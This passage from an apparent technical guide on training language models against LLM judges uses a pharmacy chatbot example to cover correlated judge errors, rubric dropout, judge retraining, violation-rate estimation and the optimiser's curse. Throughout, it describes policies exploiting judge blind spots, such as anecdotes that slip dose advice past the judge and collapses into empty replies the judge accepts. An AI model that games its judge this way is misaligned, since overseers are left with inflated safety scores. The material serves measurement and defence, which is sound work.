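The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority was predicted to be right 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs.

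Picking judges from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since a third of the pairs came from those that people disagreed about most. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two replies. Newer models are now available, so a developer should measure the correlation among the judges it plans to use.

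A panel's miss rate can't be read directly from its number of effective votes, so the middle column below comes from a standard statistical model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial), with an assumed correlation of 0.391 for both kinds of error. Each judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant replies.

| Rule for three judges | Identical errors | Correlation 0.391 | Independent errors |
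|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: missed violations | 20% | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| Majority: false alarms | 2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Any flag counts: missed violations | 20% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Any flag counts: false alarms | 2% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Taking a majority vote barely helps when the judges' errors are correlated. Counting a violation whenever any judge flags one cuts misses by two-thirds, but it doubles false alarms to 4%, above the pharmacy's 2% limit.

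An average error rate also hides the kinds of violation that every judge misses. Suppose one violation in ten is an anecdote that all three judges miss, and their other misses are independent. The majority vote then misses 13.1% of violations before training. Training can still shift the policy toward these anecdotes, and the panel misses all of them, just as the five-judge vote in the previous section still led the policy to refuse questions about former states.

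More elaborate ways of combining votes have had mixed results. The methods that gave stable results in Kohli's tests closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels to set the weights. *CARE*, a method for combining scores that models the judges' shared biases, was more accurate than simpler methods. Gupta and Joshi point out that neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

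A second judge is more useful if the developer chooses it for a particular job. It can recheck replies to dose questions that the main judge passed, to reduce misses, or recheck only the flagged replies, to reduce false alarms. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that reviews only the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Adding this model improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, but they did not report how many wrong answers it accepted.

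### Changing what is scored at each step

Training can exploit a judge's error most easily when the same criterion earns the same reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion always counts. They tested this with rubrics that supplied the reward, without a separate cost or limit:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm drops a chosen share of the criteria at random and keeps at least three.
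2. It scores all replies to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.
3. It draws a new selection at the next step. Tests always use the full rubric.

The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy on outside benchmarks with different rubrics. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which was too expensive for scoring every training reply.

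Without dropout, both judges' scores for the largest model on the medical benchmark rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. The next table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and benchmark | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
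|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one. Dropping 30% to 50% of criteria worked best. At 60%, the largest model scored 0.5 points lower on the medical benchmark than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

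Most settings had only one training run, and the medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. The 3-point medical gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout. A second run of that setting averaged 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical intuition for the method. Suppose two replies each beat the average for their prompt by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both replies keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the single-criterion lead and 1 point for the four-criterion lead. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. They do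 not claim to have proved that this explains the results.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because independent 50% dropout removes both copies of a requirement only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six comparisons the team reports. The 2.8-point gain is again from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, but independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs there.

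Dropout made little difference to the best score during training. On the science benchmark, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and at 69.8% with 50% dropout, and both scores then fell by more than 16 points. Checking the policy regularly with a stronger judge and keeping the best version helps far more than adding dropout and training to the end.

The pharmacy could apply dropout to its usefulness rubric, but it should score the prohibition at every step, because violations would go unpenalised at any step that dropped it. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as an extension they have not explored.

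### Counting uncertain cases as costly

Some violations get through because training relies on estimates of cost, and choosing the lowest estimate favours those that are too low by chance. Suppose two kinds of reply both have a true cost of 10%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The lower of the two estimates is 5% unless both are 15%, so its average is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 15% = 7.5%. Each estimate is right on average, but the chosen one is too low. In general, with errors ε that average zero,

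E[min(Q₁ + ε₁, Q₂ + ε₂)] ≤ min(Q₁, Q₂)

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated robots that had to reach goals or run while keeping their total cost under a limit. Two standard algorithms learned to predict an action's future cost, and both consistently underestimated it.

The team's correction, MICE, stores unsafe situations in memory. When the robot enters a similar situation, the algorithm adds an extra cost, which is larger the closer the situation is to its ten nearest stored matches. It gives this extra cost more weight when predictions have been too low and less when they have been too high. In eight tasks, MICE reduced violations while performing about as well as the other methods or better. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked worse, and adding 5 caused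 more violations than adding 3.

Gao, Ding and colleagues tested MICE in a simulator that supplied the true cost of every situation, not on language models. MICE therefore corrects errors in predicted cost but does not recover violations that a judge misses. A violation that the judge scores as 0 would never enter MICE's memory. GRPO does not learn to predict future cost, so it has no such predictions to correct.

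A developer could borrow the idea by adding a penalty to passed replies that resemble confirmed misses, or to those on which the judge is unsure. Suppose people label 100 anecdotes that the pharmacy's judge passed, and 30 of them break the rule. A penalty of 0.3 on every such anecdote would correct the judged violation rate for this group. But it would penalise the 70 harmless anecdotes as much as the 30 violations, so the policy would learn to avoid anecdotes rather than to leave advice out of them. The penalty is a reasonable stopgap while the developer improves the judge, but it does nothing about violations that the judge passes with confidence and that resemble no known miss.

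### Relabelling replies and retraining the judge

Only fresh labels can teach the judge about kinds of violation that appear during training. The developer pauses training at intervals, or when one of the warning signs of exploitation appears, and runs this loop:

1. **Sample.** Draw random replies from those the judge passed, plus passed replies that look suspicious and some flagged ones. Suspicious replies include those a second judge rejects and those with a phrase that has begun to spread.
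2. **Label.** People judge the replies without seeing the verdicts, and a second person rechecks every violation.
3. **Retrain.** The developer adds the suspicious and flagged replies to the judge's training data. Each new violation should have a close permitted partner, such as an anecdote that gives no advice, so that the judge doesn't learn to flag every anecdote.
4. **Test.** The new judge scores the random replies, which the developer has kept out of the training data, along with the older test set and the permitted questions used to detect over-refusal.
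5. **Resume.** Training continues with the new judge, preferably from a version of the policy saved before the exploit spread.

The best evidence for such a loop comes from the study in Gupta and Joshi's survey in which some policies collapsed into empty replies. The researchers retrained the judge on short strings it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two datasets recurred. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The study used only one policy-judge pair, and its exploits were much simpler than a persuasive anecdote.

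A new round does not always produce a better score on fresh replies. Safe RLHF's retrained cost models, for example, were less accurate than its first one.

The choice of which problems to label also matters. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a model on its own majority answers and obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The random sample in the loop is still needed to measure the judge.

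The pharmacy could stop relabelling after two consecutive rounds in which people find no violations among 300 randomly chosen passed replies, provided that refusals of permitted questions have not increased. One such round is not enough. If 1% of passed replies broke the rule, a sample of 300 would still contain no violations 4.9% of the time. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such sample would be about 40%, while the chance of two in a row would be about 2%. If new kinds of violation continue to appear, the developer should go back to the best earlier policy, strengthen the KL penalty or keep the model away from the affected questions. The developer should check the final policy on a new sample, because it used the earlier ones to decide when to stop.

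Suppose each round of labelling uses 300 random passed replies, 200 suspicious ones and 100 flagged ones. At two minutes each, the 600 labels take 20 hours, or 100 hours for five rounds, before any rechecking. After a round's test, its random replies can be added to the judge's training data, but the next test needs new ones. Labelling is likely to cost more than retraining a small judge, and medical questions may need a pharmacist's time.

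### Matching repairs to errors

| Repair | Missed violations | False alarms | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed definition | Reduces | Reduces | Judges agree on a wrong reading |
| Attacking and repairing the rule | Reduces | Can increase | New wording catches permitted replies |
| More accurate judge | Reduces | Reduces | The old blind spot remains |
| Majority of several judges | Reduces slightly | Reduces slightly | Judges share blind spots |
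| Flag if any judge flags | Reduces | Increases | The limit becomes impossible to meet |
| Second judge for flagged replies only | Can increase | Reduces | It overturns correct flags |
| Rubric dropout | Makes them harder to exploit | Untested | It drops the prohibition itself |
| Extra cost for uncertain replies | Penalises some | Increases | The policy gives up a harmless style |
| Relabelling and retraining | Reduces | Reduces, if people also label flagged replies | The policy finds a new gap |

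## Estimating the trained model's violation rate

Once training ends, the pharmacy can have the judge score tens of thousands of the final policy's replies, but it can pay people to label only a few hundred. Several statistical methods combine the judge's scores with the human labels. They differ most importantly in whether the labeled replies must come from the final policy or can come from an earlier model, because training changes which violations remain.

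### Correcting the judged rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag others. Applied to a judge, it takes the earlier formula for the judged rate, p = f + (1 − m − f)v, and solves it for the true rate:

v = (p − f) / (1 − m − f) = (p − f) / J

Suppose the judge flags 590 of 10,000 replies. On labelled replies, it missed 20 of 100 violations and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 compliant replies. The estimated violation rate is (0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 5.0%.

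Chance affects all three measured rates, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include all three in the standard error:

√[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − v)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + v² · m(1 − m)/n₁ ] / J

N is the number of judged replies, n₀ the number of labelled compliant replies and n₁ the number of labelled violations. In the example, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 3.3% to 6.7%. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. This changes the example's interval to 3.1% to 6.6%.

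Almost four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because nearly all replies are compliant. Judging another 100,000 replies would therefore barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about five to compliant replies for every one assigned to a violation.

The formula assumes that replies are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the same correction to pairs of comments on scientific papers. To account for dependence between pairs from the same paper, it resampled whole papers 10,000 times and recalculated the estimate each time. The pharmacy could resample whole questions in the same way.

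Some developers only need to know whether the true rate is below some tolerance. For this, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the tolerance into a judged rate and subtracting a margin for chance. With the figures above, a 5% tolerance corresponds to a judged rate of 5.9%. Limiting the risk of wrongly passing the policy to 5% requires a margin of 1.1 points, so the policy passes only if the judge flags fewer than 4.8% of its replies.

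### When the judge is weak

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the measured rates. Suppose the judge misses 50% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of compliant replies, so J = 0.2. If the true rate is 5% and the numbers of verdicts and labels stay the same, the margin of error grows from 1.7 points to 20. A one-point error in f moves the estimate by almost five points.

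Some judges in real use are about this weak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judges missed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives J = 0.46. That panel would flag about 40% of the replies from a model that broke the rules in 5% of them. The paper therefore warns against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise, and compares each system with a fixed reference.

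The correction can also produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labels to estimate how often the judge identified nonexistent items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

People's labels alone can give a more precise estimate than the judge's scores corrected with those labels. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with counting violations in the same number of randomly chosen labelled replies. If the judge errs equally often on violations and compliant replies, the correction is more precise only when J is above about 0.71. Even at J = 0.9, it is more precise only if the true rate is between 6% and 94%, and a developer enforcing a prohibition hopes for a rate below 6%. The pharmacy's judge raises few false alarms,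 so at a true rate of 5% its correction would have about 8% less variance than counting. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on people's choices between chatbot replies met the condition for the correction to be more precise, although one did on an easier benchmark.

### Starting from the labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the violation rate in a random, human-labelled sample of the final policy's replies. It uses the judge only to correct for an unlucky sample:

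v = y + w(p − p′)

Here y is the violation rate in the labelled sample, p′ is the judged rate in that sample, and p is the judged rate in the much larger set without labels. The weight w (λ in the papers) sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. At w = 0 the scores have no effect, and w = 1 gives plain PPI. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the weight and a way to choose it to minimise the estimate's variance.

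In the earlier example with the KL penalty, the policy broke the rule in 10.6% of its replies to a question about doses, but the judge flagged only 3.3%. Suppose people label 400 of the policy's replies and find 40 violations, and the judge flags 12 of the same 400. The judge flags 3.3% of another 10,000 replies, compared with 3.0% of the labelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too few violations. The best weight for this difference is about 0.89, and the estimate is 10% + 0.89 × (3.3% − 3.0%) = 10.3%.

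The judge misses every anecdote in both sets, so these misses do not bias the estimate. The method needs no assumption about the kinds of error the judge makes, but it does require people to label a random sample of replies from the same policy and the same mix of questions as the larger set. If J is close to zero, the best weight is too, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. In this example, the judge's verdicts make 400 labels about as informative as 550 would be without a judge.

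In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 replies, of which 20, 100 or 200 were labelled. For a judge with J = 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using labels for 10% of the comparisons. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. Intervals around the uncorrected judged rate were narrow, but in several settings they never contained the true value.

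### Maximum likelihood with limits on the judge

Another method estimates v, m and f together by finding the values that make all the observed data most probable. Each labelled reply falls into one of four cells, with these probabilities:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | v(1 − m) | vm |
| **Compliant** | (1 − v)f | (1 − v)(1 − f) |

An unlabelled reply contributes only the judge's verdict, which has probability p if the judge flags the reply and 1 − p if it does not. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for all replies. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples, the estimate that maximises this likelihood is as precise as the PPI++ estimate with the best weight.

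In small samples, the estimates of m and f can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting each error rate to a range calculated from the labels. For example, if the judge caught 8 of 10 labelled violations, the default setting would keep its estimated catch rate between 60% and 88%. The range narrows as people label more replies.

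This adds some bias but reduces variance. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the developer fixes values for the judge's error rates in advance. If those values are wrong, the bias remains however much data is collected, so the unrestricted method is more accurate once there is enough data. When violations are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes far more bias than an equal error in the miss rate (19 times as much when the true violation rate is 5%).

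The team tested the method on toxic comments and on Alpaca-7B's replies in a safety dataset from the Peking University group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. A version that grouped replies by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates separately in each group reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Like PPI++, both versions require the labelled and unlabelled replies to come from the same model.

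### Reusing another model's labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction appears to avoid that condition as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled and test sets. Lee and colleagues kept those rates the same in a simulation where the test set's true accuracy was 50% and the labelled set's accuracy varied from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased, while plain PPI did not. But training against the judge changes its error rates, so the pharmacy can't rely on measuring the judge once, on the starting model, and applying the result to every later policy.

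In the KL example, which had no false alarms, training raised the judge's miss rate from 10% to 69%. Correcting the final policy's judged violation rate with the original 10% miss rate therefore gives 3.7% instead of 10.6%. More labels from the starting model would narrow the interval around 3.7% without correcting the error. With 10,000 verdicts and 1,000 labelled violations, the 95% interval would run from 3.3% to 4.1%.

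Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of this error for models' accuracy. For violations, it becomes

error = [(1 − v)(f_new − f_old) − v(m_new − m_old)] / J_old

In the example, this error is −0.106 × (0.69 − 0.10)/0.9, or about −7 percentage points. Training against a judge tends to raise its miss rate and lower its false-alarm rate. Both changes make the error more negative, so using the old error rates will usually make the trained policy look safer than it is.

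PPI++ can't avoid the problem by using another model's labels. Suppose the developer has labels for model C and wants the violation rate for model A. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the difference between the models' judged rates is J times the difference between their true rates. The weight must therefore be 1/J to recover the true difference, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

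Fiedler also tested shared labels on real answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and the judge Mistral Large assessed their reasoning without seeing the final answer. On biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
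|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | |
| Raw judge verdicts | 69.9% | 65.9% to 74.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels | 24.4% | 0% to 44.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, Gemma's labels | 57.5% | 0% to 100% |
| PPI++, Gemma's labels | 80.6% | 75.5% to 85.5% |

Correcting with the other model's labels was much worse than not correcting. It also reversed the comparison. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

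PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14 points, and the interval for this difference excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes the overestimate to the poor judge. An unlucky sample of labelled questions seems at least as likely a cause, because using a second judge with the same sample produced almost the same overestimate.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. A large difference is a reason not to share labels, but sharing can also fail when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly equal. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, reached a similar conclusion about moving a judge's calibration between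 subjects. Across 1,176 transfers, the change in the judge's accuracy was only weakly related to whether the calibration still worked.

Old labels sometimes carry over. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used replies from Llama 3.3 70B to learn how a cheap judge's scores related to a stronger model's scores. The relationship held, on average, for a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a model told to be unhelpful, where quality estimates based on it were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these models had trained against the judge, so the three successes are weak evidence that the relationship would hold for a policy that has.

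Landesberg and Narayan advise checking each new policy with 50 to 200 labels. In the KL example, 200 labels would be enough to reveal the rise in missed violations, much as the earlier alarm does with 300 passed replies. But this check needs labels from the final policy, and the pharmacy can use those same labels to estimate the violation rate directly.

### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes how far a judge's verdicts can be from the truth in a working product, an AI agent that took orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether each test conversation passed. People then read the full transcripts, including the agent's actions, and recorded recurring problems.

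In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found, or 22%. With so few problems, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 6% to 55%. Pooled across several batches, the catch rate was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The AI judge had flagged many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 faults under tone.

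Those scores had no effect on the final verdict, because the developers had programmed the check to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. A developer can test for this kind of fault by planting an obvious violation and checking whether it changes the cost that training receives.

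The judge was also worse at detecting faults that depended on several turns. In one test, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that did not compare the allergy with the cart could pass the agent's last message.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the Rogan–Gladen correction. If a check catches 20% of defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of conversations, the corrected rate is 10%/0.2 = 50%. They call this a rough illustration because they measured the catch rate over recurring problems rather than single conversations and did not measure false alarms. For the batch with no flags, the correction gives (0 − f)/J, which is zero or negative whatever the miss rate. Any method that reweights the flags also fails here, because there are none to reweight.

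They conclude that a judged rate of zero can't be used to estimate the true rate without human data. More exactly, it can't be used if the miss rate is unknown. If the check were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the true rate below about 15%, with 95% confidence. But the check caught none of the 23 defects in this batch, and a check that catches no defects will give a judged rate of zero whatever the true rate is. Constrained training can similarly end with a judged rate near zero because the only violations left are ones the judge misses.

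### Labelling the replies that the judge passed

The pharmacy can avoid estimating m and f altogether by having people label a random sample of the final policy's passed replies. The true rate is then

(share flagged × share of those that violate) + (share passed × share of those that violate)

In the KL example, the judge flags 3.3% of replies, all of which are violations. If people label 400 of the replies the judge passed and find 30 violations (7.5%), the estimated violation rate is 3.3% + 96.7% × 7.5% = 10.6%, which matches the true rate.

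The exact 95% upper bound on the violation rate among passed replies is the rate at which the chance of finding 30 or fewer violations is 5%, which here is 10.0%. The 95% upper bound on the policy's true rate is therefore 3.3% + 96.7% × 10.0% = 13.0%. This calculation counts every flagged reply as a violation, so the bound holds even if the developer has not labelled any of them. If the judge wrongly flags many replies, labelling some of the flagged replies will lower the bound.

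*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, gives a real example on a similar scale. People reviewed 400 replies that an AI judge had scored and found 33 unsafe replies marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe. The formula above requires the violation rate among replies the judge passed, and 33/400 is not that rate because the 400 also included replies the judge had flagged.

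If people find no violations among n passed replies, the upper bound on the violation rate among passed replies is the q at which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For n = 300, this gives 0.99%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels. Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 1% of the final policy's replies and people find no violations in 300 passed replies. The true rate across all replies is then at most 1% + 99% × 0.99% = 1.98%, just inside the pharmacy's 2% limit. If the judge flags 2%, the upper bound on the true rate is 3.0%, and the pharmacy would need to label flagged replies too.

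A low overall bound can hide a high violation rate on one subject. If 8% of customers' questions are about doses, a random sample of 300 passed replies includes only about 24 about doses. Finding no violations in those 24 is consistent with a violation rate of up to 12% on dose questions. The pharmacy should label a separate sample of a few hundred replies about doses, then calculate the overall rate by weighting the rates for dose replies and other replies by their real shares.

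The sample must also be new, as in the relabelling loop. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, a 2026 paper on measuring what a filter misses, requires separate labels for designing the filter and for computing the final bound. Choosing the policy with the best result among many candidates adds a further bias, which the next section covers.

### Errors in the people's labels

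All these estimates assume that people's labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by having two people label the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 72 conversations (90%), but one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, the defect was real and one person had missed it. Together with the eight that both flagged, that makes 15 real defects. Despite the high agreement, the person who flagged fewer missed at least six of them, or 40%.

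An audit underestimates the violation rate when its reviewers miss violations. If the pharmacy's reviewers catch only 80% of violations, the 30 they found among 400 passed replies represent about 37.5, and the estimated true rate rises from 10.6% to 12.4%. The upper bound from finding no violations in 300 replies rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, or to 1.7% if they catch only 60%.

False alarms by reviewers matter more as the true violation rate falls. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of compliant replies as violations, a policy that never breaks the rule will appear to break it in 1% of its replies. Rechecking each reported violation, as when measuring the judge, removes most of these mistakes but doesn't catch violations that the first reviewer missed.

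To estimate how many violations the first labeler misses, the pharmacy can have a second person label some of the replies that the first one passed, or mix in replies that a pharmacist has already confirmed as violations. Like the violations planted for the judge, the mixed-in violations are useful only if they are as hard to spot as the final policy's own, which are mostly anecdotes.

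## Setting a safety margin that holds for the model that training selects

The upper bounds in the last section hold for one finished policy that people check once, on new replies. But a training run leaves dozens of saved versions, and the pharmacy may also try several limits and KL weights before it picks a policy to release. A safety margin has to hold for the policy it picks, even though training itself favours the replies that the judge scores best.

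### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the pharmacy has ten saved policies that each break the rule in 3% of replies, above its 2% limit. People label 300 random replies from each policy, which passes if at most 6 of them (2%) are violations. Each measured rate is unbiased, but each policy has a 20% chance of passing, so there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. The policies that pass have an average measured rate of 1.7%, compared with their true rate of 3%.

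*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes the same effect when planners choose medical treatments or maintenance schedules under a budget. Smith and Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also made the lower of the two cost estimates too low in the earlier example.

The size of the error depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy the measurements are. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gives the average amount by which the best-looking of K candidates is worse than it looks. With independent errors, it simplifies to

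a · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the measurement errors, and s is the standard deviation of the candidate policies' true rates. a is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 300 labels and a true rate near 3%, e is about one percentage point. If s is also one point, the lowest measured rate among 4 candidates is too low by 0.7 points on average, and the lowest among 16 by 1.25 points. Four times as many labels would reduce the average error for 4 candidates to 0.2 points.

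Hu and Tang measured the effect on written instructions rather than trained policies. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and a loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on the same set of items each time. With a set of 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias from the measured improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so even estimates from fresh labels need a margin for chance.

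### A margin for chance errors

One rule that Kim and Jang consider adds a margin to the estimated cost:

estimated cost + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

In their problems, the standard deviation describes how much the cost varies from one patient or machine to another. For a violation rate, the developer should use the standard error of the measured rate. With k = 1.64 and 300 labels, a policy passes only if it has at most 3 violations, and the chance that at least one of the ten bad policies passes falls from 90% to 18%.

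Kim and Jang prefer another rule because a value of k does not correspond to any stated tolerance. The pharmacy example supports their objection. If measured rates followed a normal distribution, k = 1.64 would let a policy exactly at the 2% limit pass about 5% of the time, but with counts this small, it passes 15% of the time.

Their alternative limits the probability that the cost exceeds the budget. With signed costs, such a limit would stop blander replies from making up for violations. With a yes/no cost, it is the same as a limit d on the violation rate, so the useful addition for the pharmacy is the allowance for several candidates. Given n independent samples of each candidate's cost, every candidate that passes has a true rate of at most d + δ, with probability 1 − η, where

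δ = √[ln(2K/η) / (2n)]

Kim and Jang applied this to a phone-notification trial with 349 participants and 17 candidate policies. At η = 5%, δ was about 0.10, so a tolerance of 20% guaranteed a limit of only 30%. Ten times as many candidates would raise δ to just 0.11, while four times as many participants would halve it. A 10-point allowance is too large for a 2% limit, so the release test at the end of this section uses exact binomial probabilities, which give much tighter bounds for rare violations.

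### Why a margin for random cases can fail

More labels reduce random errors but don't help with violations that the judge consistently misses. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how badly a margin can fail for this reason in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. They studied engineering problems in which a solver looks for the cheapest design that meets a constraint, such as a minimum water pressure. Calculating the true constraint is slow, so the solver uses a learned approximation, which corresponds to the judge.

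Engineers can use *conformal prediction* to set a margin for the approximation's errors. They draw random designs, measure how far the approximation understates each one's true constraint value, and choose a margin large enough to cover 90% of these errors. The margin then covers the error for a new random design about 90% of the time.

Thind and colleagues prove with a simple example that this guarantees nothing about the design the solver picks. A design is a point (u, v) in a square with sides of length 1, and the two constraints are

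true constraint: u + v − 1 ≤ 0

approximation: v − 1 ≤ 0

The approximation ignores u, so its error is u. For random points, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the 90% margin is about 0.9. Adding this margin to the approximation gives the constraint v − 0.1 ≤ 0, so the solver may choose any point with v up to 0.1.

The solver minimises wu − v, where w varies from task to task. A larger v always lowers this objective, so the solver sets v to its maximum, 0.1. If w is positive, it sets u = 0, so the true constraint equals −0.9 and the design is safe. If w is negative, it sets u = 1, so the true constraint equals 0.1 and the design violates it. The violation rate is the share of tasks with negative w, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% makes the violations smaller but no less frequent.

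In the pharmacy example, u could measure how much a reply relies on an anecdote to give its advice, a feature the judge does not score. If customers prefer anecdotes, a stricter cut-off on the features the judge does score won't exclude replies that use them.

Statisticians often correct for a changed mix by weighting each held-out example by its probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one. In the square, the solver returns only two points, and a random draw has no chance of landing exactly on either, so the weights don't exist. Thind and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever the approximation's errors vary continuously and the learned constraint is *active*, meaning that the solver stops exactly at its boundary. In one of their studies, the constraint was active for 64% of the returned designs on one problem and 70% on another.

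For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the weights do exist in the ideal case. The earlier forecast of the true violation rate used them, but it was unreliable for replies that the starting model rarely writes.

### Engineering tests of a 90% margin

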